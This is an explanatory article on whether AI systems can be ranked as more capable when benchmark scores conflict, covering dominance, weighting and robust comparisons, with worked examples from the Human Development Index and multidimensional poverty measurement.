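# Can AI systems be ranked as more capable when capability has many dimensions?

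## What "more capable" means when there are several scores

An AI system's capability is what it can do, such as write a working program, solve an equation or read a chart. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A single benchmark ranks systems by score, but different benchmarks often rank the same systems differently. When they do, checking the claim that "system A is more capable than system B" requires a further rule for comparing systems across benchmarks. Economists have studied the same problem since at least the 1970s, because countries and households also differ in income, health and schooling at once, and much of what follows draws on their work. The question matters in practice for AI because some laws and company safety policies attach duties to a system's overall capability.

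### Profiles that cross

Take three invented systems with three scores each, out of 100.

| System | Programming | Mathematics | Reading images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 65 | 75 | 55 |
| C | 85 | 78 | 60 |

Each row is a *capability profile*, the list of a system's scores on each ability or benchmark. One system *dominates* another when it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) uses the same definition for engineering problems, where a designer trades cost against quality. C dominates A and B because it beats both at everything. A is better than B at programming but worse at mathematics and images, so A and B are *incomparable*, meaning that neither dominates the other and their profiles are not equal. Dominance is therefore a *partial order*,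 an ordering that ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

The scores must come from the same kind of test. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which sets out a method for profiling language models for particular applications, treats comparisons between measurements from different evaluation contexts as meaningless. It also keeps measurement error out of the definition of "more capable", because counting close scores as ties can make the ordering inconsistent. If scores within two points of each other count as tied, 70 ties with 72 and 72 ties with 74, but 70 does not tie with 74.

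A system is *maximal* in a group if no other system dominates it, and *greatest* if it dominates all the others. In a group of only A and B, both are maximal and neither is greatest. If C is added, C is greatest. Suppose the group also includes D, a programming specialist with scores of 90, 40 and 30. C is far ahead of D on two dimensions, but D scores higher in programming, so nothing dominates D. C and D are then both maximal, and the group no longer has a greatest member.

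*Beyond Leaderboards* proves that a finite group always has at least one maximal member. If we start with any system and keep moving to one that dominates it, we can never return to a system we have left. Because the group is finite, we must eventually reach a system that nothing dominates. A greatest member, however, may not exist. The phrase "the most capable AI system in the world" presupposes one, but a single specialist like D is enough to rule it out.

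### Every weighting at once

The usual way to rank a crossing pair is with a *composite index*, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The order of the pair then depends on the weights someone chooses, whereas a system that dominates another ranks higher under any positive weights.

To see why, suppose that C scores at least as high as A on every dimension. If no weight is negative, each term in C's sum is at least as large as the matching term in A's, so C's total is at least as high. *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Hamel and Kostner, 2024) builds its ranking method on this fact. The converse also holds. If C's total is at least as high under every non-negative weighting, it is at least as high when programming gets 100% of the weight, so C's programming score must be at least as high. The same goes for the other two dimensions. The two conditions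 are therefore equivalent. If C also scores strictly higher on at least one dimension and every weight is positive, its total is strictly higher.

A weighted sum counts ten points as the same amount everywhere on a scale, but going from 85 to 95 on a benchmark may take far more ability than going from 45 to 55. If scores are only *ordinal*, meaning they give an order and nothing else, any relabelling that preserves the order is as good as the original. With half the weight on programming and a quarter on each of the other dimensions, A totals 67.5 and B totals 65. If A's programming score of 80 is relabelled as 70 and B's stays at 65, A is still the better programmer, but its total drops to 62.5 and B leads.

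No such relabelling changes whether one system dominates another. An evaluation is increasing if it is a formula whose result never falls when a score rises. One system scores at least as high as another on every dimension exactly when every increasing evaluation puts it at least as high. The proof is the one just given, because "look only at programming" is an increasing evaluation. Suites that mix ordinal scores with scores whose distances are meaningful are harder still. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, a paper on concepts such as welfare and biodiversity, draws on a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya, which shows that several plausible conditions on combining the two kinds of score contradict each other.

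For A and B, even if the points are taken at face value, the weights decide. A leads by 15 points on programming and trails by 15 on mathematics and 5 on images. Write p, m and v for the three weights, which sum to 1. A has the higher total when 15p > 15m + 5v. If mathematics and images share the remainder equally, the ranking reverses at p = 40%, where both systems total 65. Without that assumption there is a band in place of a point:

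- With more than half the weight on programming, A wins however the rest is divided.
- With less than a quarter on programming, B wins however the rest is divided.
- In between, the winner depends on the split between mathematics and images.

Equal weights put B first, by 65 to 63.3. Of all possible weightings, counted evenly, 37.5% put A first. Neither figure is enough by itself to rank A and B, since equal weights are also a choice. Hamel and Kostner point out that a reader cannot tell from the totals alone whether the higher-ranked item is better in every respect or whether the method itself produced the order. They think people often neglect this loss of information when discussing ranking methods.

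### How fast dominance disappears

Allmendinger and colleagues give a simple estimate of how often one system in a pair will dominate the other. It assumes that ties are negligible, that results on different dimensions are independent, and that either system is equally likely to win on each. With d dimensions, each system has a 1/2^d chance of winning on all of them, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2^(1−d). This is 50% for two dimensions, 25% for three, about 6% for five and about 0.2% for ten. Twenty systems make 190 pairs, and with ten independent scores, fewer than one of those pairs would be expected to show dominance.

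They also counted maximal solutions, those that no other candidate dominates, in artificial optimisation problems with 1,024 candidates each. Fewer than 5% of the candidates were maximal with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty. With twenty objectives, being maximal barely distinguishes one candidate from another.

AI scores are positively correlated, though, which can make dominance much more likely. Suppose the gap between two systems on each of ten dimensions is the sum of a shared part and a separate part with equal variance, so that the correlation between any two dimensions is one half. The shared part and the ten separate parts then behave like eleven independent draws from one bell curve centered on zero. A given system wins on every dimension when the shared part, with its sign reversed, is the smallest of the eleven, which has a 1 in 11 chance. Since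 either system could be the winner, dominance ranks 2 pairs in 11, or 18%, compared with 0.2% if the scores were independent.

How correlated real scores are seems to depend a good deal on which tests are included. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a single capability number to each model and finds that it predicts most benchmark scores well, though it notes that one model may lead in coding and trail in multimodal tasks. It cites a related analysis in which two components explain most of the variation. The first is close to general capability, and the second separates out models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for each of several systems. The profiles had much the same shape at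 different heights, with language near the top and planning near the bottom in almost all of them. Profiles like these are the best case for dominance, because a system with a higher profile will tend to score higher on every ability.

*ReLE* (2026), an evaluation of Chinese language models on 22 dimensions, found much less agreement, with an average correlation between dimensions of 0.26. If scores followed a bell curve and every two dimensions had that correlation, one model would dominate the other in about 1% of pairs, compared with one in two million if the dimensions were independent.

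The choice of dimensions matters as much as their number. Adding a dimension can never make an incomparable pair comparable, but it can undo a ranking that held on all the others, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with ability. In *ReLE*, specialised agent models scored 74.8 on tool use, while general commercial models scored 62.4. *ReLE* attributes the gap to developers training the agents on the exact format of the test, while the general models lost points for wordy answers or for not calling tools in the required format. A general model that was better on every other dimension would therefore fail to dominate such an agent because of formatting.

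### Ranking only where the weightings agree

The economist Amartya Sen considered incomplete rankings useful. In *The Concept of Development* (1988), he starts from a list of things that people agree are valuable, such as long life and education, and takes dominance on that list as the minimum ranking. People who disagree about exact weights may still agree on a range. Ranking only the pairs that every weighting in the range orders the same way gives a partial order that ranks more pairs than dominance does. Narrowing the range adds more pairs. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) argued that comparisons of advantage between people can work the same way, based on where different points of view overlap.

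*Capabilities and Human Dilemmas* (Bellanca and Biggeri, 2013) quotes a small example of his. Four judges value a unit of x at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of y. All four therefore prefer one x and two y to two x and one y, although neither bundle dominates the other. The invented systems C and D are a similar case. D leads by 5 points on programming but trails by 38 and 30 on the other two scores, so it needs more than 85% of the weight on programming to rank first. Anyone who thinks programming deserves less than that must rank C first.

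A *weight-robust comparison* ranks two profiles the same way under every weighting in a stated set. Hamel and Kostner describe a form that a committee could use, in which each criterion has a minimum and a maximum weight. It is easy to check because the gap between two totals changes linearly with the weights, so only the corners of the permitted set need testing. The drawback is that it allows some *compensation*, where a high score on one dimension makes up for a low score on another. For example, C's mathematics makes up for its slightly weaker programming. If only programming matters, this is a mistake, and the permitted weights should reflect that.

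Some philosophers deny that "more capable" can leave two systems unranked. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that every genuine comparative in natural language is complete, so if two things can be assessed for cleverness, one is at least as clever as the other. They reject Hans Kamp's proposed counterexample, in which Smith is slower-witted than Jones but much better at mathematical problems, and neither is cleverer. One argument for completeness relies on the principle that if x is good and y is not, then x is better than y. Carlson and Risberg (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments from that principle and defend incomparability. If a law labels system B "highly capable" but not system A, readers will apply the same principle and conclude that B is more capable.

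The dispute probably matters less for a table of scores than it seems to. Dorr and colleagues exclude phrases such as "at least as interested in every subject", which plainly leave some pairs unranked, and dominance is a relation of that kind. If they are right, there is a truth about whether A or B is more capable, but it does not follow that anyone can find the weights that would reveal it.

The more practical objection is that people must still make decisions. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, answers with an example in which x and y are each better than z, but neither x nor y is at least as good as the other. A sensible person takes x or y and rejects z. Choosing well requires a maximal option, one that no other option beats, but not a best one. Sen illustrates this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better, though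 either would have done. Sen calls some gaps in a ranking *tentative* because more information would close them. Others remain after all the reasoning is finished. More testing may show whether A is the better programmer, but it will not settle how much programming should count.

In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) apply this approach to formal criteria for social welfare, with pandemic response and global environmental policy in mind. In Bellanca and Biggeri's version of the fable, however, the exhausted donkey needs both oats and water and can reach only one. They argue that an arbitrary pick is often not enough in such dilemmas, because people need reasons for what they do.

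### Two tests for a rule

Sen's answer works well for choosing one option from several. A hospital that needs one system can take any maximal one that meets its needs. But a law that imposes duties on "highly capable" systems must classify every system as covered or not covered, and the developer of A will ask why the law covers A but not B. Saying that either system would have been an acceptable choice does not answer this well. Two tests help to identify which classification rules allow a better answer.

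The first is whether the rule is *monotone*, meaning that if it covers one system, it also covers every system that dominates it. A rule aimed at specialists that covers any system whose programming score exceeds its mathematics score by at least 15 points is not monotone, because it covers A but not C, which is better at everything. An index with a cutoff is monotone as long as no weight is negative, because a dominating system always has at least as high a total. Rules that apply when any one, all, or at least k of the scores cross their own cutoffs are also monotone, and they need no weights.

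The second test is whether the verdict stays the same under every reasonable weighting. An index cutoff can fail this test. Suppose the cutoff is 66. With half the weight on programming and a quarter on each of the other scores, A totals 67.5 and B 65, so the rule covers A but not B. With half the weight on mathematics, A falls to 62.5 and B rises to 67.5, so the rule covers B instead. C is well above the cutoff under both weightings. D, the best programmer of the four, is below it under both, at 62.5 and then 50. The verdict on D is stable, but a legislator worried mainly about cyberattacks would still have reason to object to it.

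## The Human Development Index: how far a ranking depends on its weights

The Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one number for each of 193 countries and territories. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990, and critics have objected to its scales, formula and equal weights for just as long (Özekin, 2024, *Recalculation of the Human Development Index via Multiplicative Data Envelopment Analysis*). The formula is short and the inputs are public, so anyone can check which rankings would stay the same with different scales, formulas or weights.

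### From years and dollars to one number

The index measures health by life expectancy at birth and living standards by gross national income (GNI) per person, adjusted for price differences between countries. It measures education by both the average years of schooling adults have had and the years a child starting school can expect. A diagram in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) shows these four indicators combined into three scores, which are then combined into the index.

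Years and dollars cannot be added together, so UNDP first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1, a step known as *normalisation*. It uses two fixed *goalposts*, a minimum that scores 0 and a maximum that scores 1:

score = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* lists the current goalposts: 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, 0 and 18 years for expected schooling, 0 and 15 years for average schooling, and $100 and $75,000 for income. A country above a maximum still scores 1 on that measure. The education score is the average of the two schooling scores. UNDP applies the formula to the logarithm of income, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 adds as much to the score as going from $20,000 to $40,000.

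Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. The 2006 version, described in *Calculating the human development indices*, measured education by adult literacy and enrolment, and income by gross domestic product. In 2010 UNDP replaced those indicators and switched to a geometric mean, as the UN's *Calculating the Human Development Index* explains. The HDI is now the cube root of the product of the three scores.

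Suppose a country scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Its arithmetic mean is 0.70, the same as that of a country that scores 0.7 on everything. Its geometric mean is only 0.62, while the balanced country's is still 0.70. Under the geometric mean, a small improvement in the weak score raises the index three times as much as an equal improvement in one of the strong ones. The 2010 switch to the geometric mean therefore limits how much strong scores can make up for a weak one, but doesn't prevent it entirely.

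### Iceland and Norway

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) came out on 1 December. Iceland ranks first with 0.975, according to B2B News' *New Zealand holds 17th place in UN human development rankings* (2026), and Norway ranks second, according to Zachrisen's *Global utvikling i krabbegir* (2026). Iceland was also ahead of Norway in the previous edition. The figures below come from that edition's table, UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025), which uses 2023 data. The scores are calculated from the goalposts.

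| | Iceland | Score | Norway | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 82.7 years | 0.965 | 83.3 years | 0.974 |
| Expected schooling | 18.9 years | 1 | 18.8 years | 1 |
| Average schooling | 13.9 years | 0.927 | 13.1 years | 0.873 |
| Education, combined | | 0.963 | | 0.937 |
| Income per person | $69,117 | 0.988 | $112,710 | 1 |
| HDI | | 0.972 | | 0.970 |

The profiles cross. Norway is ahead on health and income, and Iceland on education. To give the dimensions unequal weights in a geometric mean, raise each score to the power of its weight before multiplying. The logarithm of the result is an ordinary weighted sum, which makes the comparison easy to work out. With weights h, e and y on health, education and income, Norway ranks first when

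0.0095h + 0.0124y > 0.0281e

At the official weights of one third each, Iceland ranks above Norway. If health and income share the remaining weight equally, Norway moves ahead once education's weight falls below about 28%. However the remaining weight is divided, Norway ranks higher when education's weight is below 25%, and Iceland does when it is above 31%. With health kept at one third, moving about five percentage points from education to income is enough to put Norway ahead. UNDP rounds the published inputs, so these thresholds could be off by a few points.

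Norway's income is well above the $75,000 maximum, and the excess does not raise its HDI. If UNDP removed only that cap and kept equal weights, Norway's HDI would be 0.989 and it would lead comfortably, which varying the weights alone would not show.

Other comparisons need no weights. New Zealand dominates India because it is higher on all four indicators. In the 2026 report, New Zealand has a life expectancy of 82.4 years, 19.2 years of expected schooling, 13.1 years of average schooling and an income of $45,462. Open Magazine's *What Does India's New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) lists India's figures as 72.5 years, 13 years, 7.3 years and $10,332.

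India's category depends on the weights. UNDP classes countries that score from 0.700 to 0.799 as having high human development, and India entered that class this year with exactly 0.700. Its scores are about 0.81 for health, 0.60 for education and 0.70 for income, so moving one percentage point of weight from health to education would put it back below the cutoff. New Zealand scores above 0.9 on all three dimensions, so it belongs in the "very high" class under every weighting.

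### Letting the weights move

The economists Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices* (2013), measure how much disagreement over weights a ranking can withstand. Their test, set out earlier in a 2009 working paper, *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, starts from the official weights and replaces a share r of them with any weighting a critic chooses. The permitted weightings range from only the official one at r = 0 to every possible one at r = 1. A comparison is robust at a given r if no permitted weighting reverses it.

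The critic's best move is to put the whole share on the dimension where the leading country trails most. Let A be the leader's advantage at the official weights and B its largest deficit on any one dimension. The ranking survives as long as (1 − r)A is at least rB, which means that

r ≤ A / (A + B)

If the leader has no deficit on any dimension, it dominates and the ranking holds even at r = 1. The test applies to weighted sums, so for the current HDI it uses the logarithms of the scores. Iceland's overall advantage over Norway is 0.0020 and its largest deficit, on income, is 0.0124, which gives a limit of 14%. The two countries tie at that limit, where the weights are about 43% on income and 29% on each of the other dimensions.

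Seth (2021), in *Weights, Robustness & Composite Indicators*, recommends tests of this kind rather than searching for better weights than equal ones. Data envelopment analysis, which Özekin uses, in its usual form scores each country under the weights that favour that country most. With no limits on the weights, Norway, Switzerland and Denmark would all get a perfect score, because all three reach the cap on income and all the weight could go there. But Norway is ahead of Denmark on both health and education, so everyone ought to rank Norway higher, and the method would score them equally. Limits on the weights would reduce this problem, but the limits would need to be justified.

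The top seven countries in the 2025 table form 21 pairs. On the published figures, one country dominates the other in only four of them: Iceland over Germany, Norway over Denmark and Sweden, and Switzerland over Sweden. In the weight test at r = 20%, where each weight can range from about 27% to 47%, twelve pairs keep their order. These are the pairs that compare Iceland, Norway or Switzerland with Denmark, Germany, Sweden or Australia. No pair within either group keeps its order, so the data support ranking the first three countries above the other four but give little support for any order within each group.

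### Why correlation helps

Countries with nearly equal totals are the hardest to rank, because each scores higher than the other on some dimension unless their scores are almost identical. The dimensions agree more across the whole world, since people in richer countries tend to live longer and have more schooling. Foster and colleagues link the share of robust comparisons to *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of country pairs that two dimensions put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

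With three dimensions and no ties, the link is exact for comparisons that survive every weighting. When two profiles cross, one dimension disagrees with the other two, so two of the three possible pairings of dimensions disagree about that pair of countries. Counting the disagreements over all pairs gives

share of dominance pairs = (1 + the sum of the three taus) / 4

If the dimensions are unrelated, every tau is zero and the share is 25%. The share rises to 70% when the average tau is 0.6, and to 85% when it is 0.8. Correlation also makes the ranking less sensitive to smaller changes in weights, because a country that leads on average will tend to have only a small deficit on its worst dimension.

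The drawback is redundancy, which Foster and colleagues also examine. If all three dimensions ranked countries identically, every comparison would be robust, but any one dimension would be enough to produce the ranking. UNDP's 2026 report introduced a separate measure that does add information, the Nature Relationship Index. Countries with low and very high HDIs have almost the same average scores on it, 0.62 and 0.61 respectively. Adding a fourth dimension to the HDI that was unrelated to the other three would undo about half of the dominance rankings.

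### When the scales are in doubt too

In *Robust Human Development Rankings* (2008), Laurens Cherchye, Erwin Ooghe and Tom Van Puyenbroeck look for rankings that hold across whole classes of weights and normalisations. This is stricter than requiring a ranking to stay stable near the official formula, and how much stricter depends on how the index combines its scores.

In the old arithmetic mean, moving a goalpost has the same effect on rankings as changing a weight. Raising the maximum life expectancy from 85 to 90 stretches the scale from 65 years to 70, so each year of life counts for a little less. A test that varies the weights therefore already covers changes to the goalposts, provided no country is above the cap.

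In a geometric mean, changing the maximum for life expectancy multiplies every country's health score by the same factor, so the order doesn't change, again apart from the effect of the cap. Changing the minimum, however, can change the order. Norway's life expectancy of 83.3 years and Iceland's of 82.7 are 63.3 and 62.7 years above the current minimum of 20, a difference of 1%. With a minimum of 50, they would be 33.3 and 32.7 years above it, a difference of nearly 2%, and Norway would overtake Iceland at equal weights.

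If any weights and any increasing scales were allowed, one country would rank above another only if it did at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. To rank more pairs of countries, people have to agree on some restriction, such as a range for the floor or limits on each weight. Seth and McGillivray (2018) assume agreed limits on the weights and test whether countries' HDI gains over time are robust to the choice of weights within those limits.

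### The price of a year of life

The economist Martin Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, objected that equal weights tell readers little about what the index actually values. Every formula that combines life expectancy with income implies a rate of exchange between them, the extra income that would make up for losing a year of life. The HDI's formula keeps that rate out of sight. With today's goalposts, for a country below the caps with income y and life expectancy L, the rate is

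value of one year = y × ln(y/100) / (L − 20)

This is the effect of one more year on the index divided by the effect of one more dollar. The table gives this ratio for New Zealand, India and an invented country close to the income floor. The last column uses today's goalposts with the old arithmetic mean.

| | Income | Life expectancy | Value of a year | Share of income | Value under arithmetic mean |
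|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | $45,462 | 82.4 | $4,460 | 9.8% | $4,630 |
| India | $10,332 | 72.5 | $910 | 8.8% | $1,050 |
| Invented country | $200 | 55 | $4 | 2.0% | $20 |

Under the arithmetic mean, an extra year of life is worth about 10% of income in every country. The geometric mean makes it worth far less where income is near the index's floor, because the health score is multiplied by an income score close to zero. In 2010 the floor was $163, according to the handout *New HDI 2010*, and Zimbabwe's income was barely above it. Ravallion calculated that the new index valued an extra year of life there at about 50 cents. UNDP has since lowered the floor to $100, so the problem now occurs at lower incomes.

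Ravallion worried that a poor country whose health system was failing could still raise its HDI with a little economic growth. He also thought the index valued schooling far too highly, at many times its economic return. On the 2026 figures, one more year of average schooling in India adds as much to its HDI as about $2,640 of extra income per person, or 26% of the country's average income. Ravallion suggested a formula, based on work by Satya Chakravarty, that puts each score on a curved scale and adds the results. This formula still limits how far a high score in one dimension can make up for a low score in another, but a low income no longer shrinks the contribution of a longer life.

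Jeni Klugman, who directed the 2010 report, and her colleagues Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi (2011) defended the new formula against this criticism in *The HDI 2010: New Controversies, Old Critiques*. In their view, the HDI measures people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, and its exchange rates are not prices for human life. An extra dollar does much more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a poor person needs fewer dollars to match the same gain in health.

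This reply works fairly well for India and New Zealand. Their dollar values differ by a factor of five, but as shares of income they are close, at 8.8% and 9.8%. It works badly for the invented country, where the share falls to 2%. Multiplying the scores causes that drop. The diminishing value of money cannot explain it, because the arithmetic version uses the same logarithm of income and keeps the share at 10%.

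An older defence is that the index has to be crude. Mahbub ul Haq, the economist who created it, wanted a single number simple enough to compete with national income for public attention. Sen had doubts about reducing so much to one figure but helped him design it.

That is a good reason to keep the formula short, but UNDP could still publish the exchange rates beside it, which is most of what Ravallion asked for.

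Testing the weights does not settle this dispute. Suppose life expectancy in the invented country falls from 55 to 54 while income grows by 10%, from $200 to $220, and schooling stays the same. The geometric HDI rises. The rise is quite robust by Foster and colleagues' test, since a critic would have to replace more than half of the official weighting to reverse it. But the arithmetic mean falls, even with the same goalposts and equal weights.

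## The global poverty index: cutoffs, counting and dominance

The HDI is built from national averages, so it can't show whether the people with little schooling are also the ones in poor health. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which UNDP publishes with a research centre at Oxford, starts from what each household lacks. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) covers 108 countries with 6.3 billion people and counts 1.2 billion of them, or 18.9%, as poor. That is 51.5 million more than in the previous update and the first rise since the index began in 2010, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026). Such a count requires classifying every household as poor or not poor, including households whose profiles cross.

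### Two cutoffs

Alkire and Foster (2011), in *Counting and multidimensional poverty measurement*, set out the method behind the index, which they had also described in a 2009 working paper of the same title. It has five steps:

1. Choose the indicators and set a cutoff for each. A household below the cutoff is *deprived* on that indicator.
2. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights sum to 1.
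3. For each household, add up the weights of the indicators on which it is deprived.
4. Set a second cutoff, k. A household is poor if its total is at least k.
5. Multiply the *headcount* H, the share of people who are poor, by the *intensity* A, the average total among the poor.

The global index has ten indicators covering health, education and living standards, and its second cutoff is one third. The invented example below has four equally weighted indicators and five households of equal size. A household can have four deprivations: no member with six years of schooling, no clean water within 30 minutes' walk, no electricity, and not enough food.

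| Household | Schooling | Walk to water | Electricity | Enough food | Deprivations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 years | 10 minutes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Q | 12 years | 45 minutes | yes | yes | 1 |
| R | 3 years | 40 minutes | yes | yes | 2 |
| S | 5 years | 20 minutes | no | no | 3 |
| T | 2 years | 60 minutes | no | no | 4 |

A *union rule* counts a household as poor if it has at least one deprivation, and an *intersection rule* counts it as poor only if it has every deprivation on the list. A *counting rule* requires at least k deprivations, so it becomes the union rule when k is one and the intersection rule when k is the length of the list.

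| Rule | Poor households | H | A | H × A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union: at least one | Q, R, S, T | 80% | 62.5% | 0.50 |
| At least two | R, S, T | 60% | 75% | 0.45 |
| At least three | S, T | 40% | 87.5% | 0.35 |
| Intersection: all four | T | 20% | 100% | 0.20 |

The union rule makes sense if every indicator is essential. But Alkire and Foster warn that with a long list of indicators, it will count most of a population as poor, including many people whom few would call poor. The intersection rule misses S, which lacks three things out of four but lives near a well. Researchers have rarely used this rule, according to the textbook chapter *Counting Approaches*. Earlier studies had already used cutoffs between the two. Mack and Lansley's 1985 study of poverty in Britain required three deprivations out of 26, and a 2003 UNICEF report on children required two.

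R and S are incomparable because R has less schooling and a longer walk to water, while S lacks electricity and food. Every rule in the table still classifies both as poor or not poor, because it compares each household with the cutoffs, not with other households. The rules are also monotone, meaning that if a household is poor, every household it dominates is poor too.

With cutoffs, a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another much less than it can in a weighted average. Q has the most schooling of the five, but no amount of schooling makes up for its long walk to water. Relabelling an ordinal scale changes nothing as long as the cutoff moves with it, because the only thing that matters is which side of the cutoff a score falls on.

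The index includes the intensity A because the headcount doesn't change when someone already counted as poor becomes more deprived. If R loses electricity, the headcount under the "at least two" rule stays at 60%, but intensity rises from 75% to 83% and the product of the two rises from 0.45 to 0.50.

The choice of weights and k matters much more for some households than for others. Suppose water gets half the weight, the other three indicators get a sixth each, and k is just above one half. R is then poor, with a total of two thirds, and S is not, with exactly one half. Equal weights and the "at least three" rule reverse both classifications. Only P and T are classified the same way under every weighting and every k. *On the robustness of multidimensional counting poverty orderings* (Azpitarte, Gallegos and Yalonetzky, 2017) notes that many governments use counting measures and that choices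 like these can change both poverty levels and comparisons.

Alkire and Foster treat k partly as a value judgement and partly as a policy tool. A government that can afford to help a tenth of the population can raise k until only about a tenth counts as poor. When comparing groups, they recommend trying other values of k, or all of them. They did this with a 2004 survey of 45,884 American adults and four equally weighted deprivations: income below the poverty line, fair or poor health, no health insurance, and no high school diploma. With k at two, 39% of Hispanic adults were poor, against 21% of Black adults and 9% of white adults. On income alone, 23% of Hispanic adults and 19% of Black adults were poor. The order of the three groups was the same for every k from one to four, but they did not vary the weights or the four deprivation cutoffs.

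The method also doesn't measure how far below a cutoff someone is. A household with no schooling counts the same as one with five years. Alkire and Foster have a version that measures these gaps, but it needs scales with a meaningful zero, and most poverty indicators are ordinal. Tavares (2026), in *Measuring the depth of multidimensional poverty with ordinal data*, proposes using ranks instead. A deprived person's depth on an indicator is the share of the population doing better than them, divided by the same share for the worst-off person. In Brazilian administrative data, some people with few deprivations were severely deprived in those few, which a count alone would miss.

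### When deprivations fall on the same people

Two invented towns, East and West, have ten adults each. In East, four adults lack both schooling and good health, and the other six lack neither. In West, five lack only schooling and the other five lack only good health.

| Share of adults | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Without schooling | 40% | 50% |
| In poor health | 40% | 50% |
| With at least one deprivation | 40% | 100% |
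| With both | 40% | 0% |

East does better than West on both dimensions when each is compared separately, but this comparison doesn't show that four people in East lack everything on the list and nobody in West does. East also has less poverty under a union rule, but West has less under an intersection rule.

*Stochastic dominance* extends dominance from single profiles to whole populations. One population dominates another if its average score is at least as high under every increasing function used to score people's profiles. *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR* (Light, 2026) starts from a theorem by Volker Strassen that gives an equivalent test for two populations of equal size. The first dominates the second if their members can be paired so that everyone in the first does at least as well on every dimension as their partner. Neither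 East nor West dominates the other, because East's four doubly deprived residents are worse off than everyone in West, and no one in West does as well as the six in East who lack nothing.

If fewer evaluations have to agree, more pairs can be ranked. *Bayesian Inference for Multidimensional Welfare Comparisons* (Gunawan, Griffiths and Chotikapanich, 2024) explains the conditions that Atkinson and Bourguignon (1982) derived for comparing two-dimensional distributions under several classes of evaluation. The ranking can depend on how the dimensions interact. Suppose a fifth adult in East loses both schooling and health, so that each deprivation now affects half of each town. If poor health does more harm to people without schooling, West is better off, because East's deprivations are concentrated on the same people. If schooling is useful only to people healthy enough to work, East is better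 off, because half its adults have both schooling and health.

In mathematical terms, the two cases differ in the sign of the evaluation's cross-derivative, which measures how the value of more health changes as schooling rises. Each case has its own test:

- If the cross-derivative is never positive, one population ranks at least as high as another under every such increasing evaluation exactly when, for every pair of poverty lines, no larger a share of its people is below both.
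- If the cross-derivative is never negative, the condition is the same except that it uses the share below at least one line.

Intersection and union headcounts therefore correspond to opposite views about how deprivations combine.

The Alkire-Foster measure leans towards the first view. With the fifth adult added, the two headcounts still disagree about the towns: 50% of East and 100% of West have at least one deprivation, while 50% of East and nobody in West have both. But H × A is 0.5 for both towns when k is one, and 0.5 against 0 when k is two, so West is never the poorer town. The reason is arithmetic. With d equally weighted indicators and H(k) for the share of people with at least k deprivations,

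H × A at cutoff k = [k × H(k) + H(k+1) + … + H(d)] / d

A population with a lower headcount at every k therefore also has a lower H × A at every k. The converse is false, as the towns show, so H × A ranks more pairs of populations than the headcount does. Alkire and Foster prove the general result, including for unequal weights.

The poverty lines are also uncertain. *Robust Multidimensional Poverty Comparisons* (Duclos, Sahn and Younger, 2006) tests whether a ranking holds when both the lines and the formula that combines the dimensions change. The method works for union, intersection and intermediate definitions of poverty. *Robust Multidimensional Spatial Poverty Comparisons in Ghana, Madagascar, and Uganda* (2006), by the same economists, applies such tests. Urban areas in one region were almost always less poor than rural areas in another when judged by household spending alone, but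 this did not always hold when other dimensions were added.

Sampling error in surveys can create or hide a small reversal. Gunawan and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that the first population dominates, that the second does, and that neither does. They compared Australia's population in different years between 2001 and 2019 on income, mental health, education and happiness.

### What "robust" means in North Macedonia

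All these tests need data on which deprivations occur together in the same people, and often nobody has collected that data. If half a town lacks schooling and half is in poor health, anywhere from none to half of its people could have both deprivations. West and the enlarged version of East are the two extremes.

Gerovska Mitev and Stojkoski (2026), in *Estimating multidimensional poverty under incomplete data in North Macedonia*, faced this problem for the country's 80 municipalities. They had six indicators of distance to services such as schools and hospitals, measured for each settlement, so they knew how those six overlap. The other seven indicators, on education, work and housing, came from census tables that give only a rate for each municipality. They gave each group of indicators half the weight and counted a household as poor if the weights of its deprivations added up to more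 than one third. If the census deprivations occur independently within each municipality, 5.01% of households are poor. Without that assumption, the data are consistent with poverty rates from 2.01% to 17.44%.

One municipality counts as robustly poorer than another when the lowest poverty level the data allow for the first is above the highest they allow for the second. At least 31.13% of households are poor in rural Staro Nagorichane and at most 3.43% in Aerodrom, a district of the capital, so Staro Nagorichane is poorer however the deprivations overlap.

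| Weight on distance to services | Range for national poverty | Robust pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.02–15.89% | 3 |
| One half | 2.01–17.44% | 517 |
| Two thirds | 6.31–19.68% | 1,560 |

The study compares these counts with 6,320 ordered pairs, which include each pair of municipalities twice. Only one order of a pair can be robust, so the maximum is 3,160. Measured against that maximum, about 0.1%, 16% and 49% of comparisons are robust under the three weightings.

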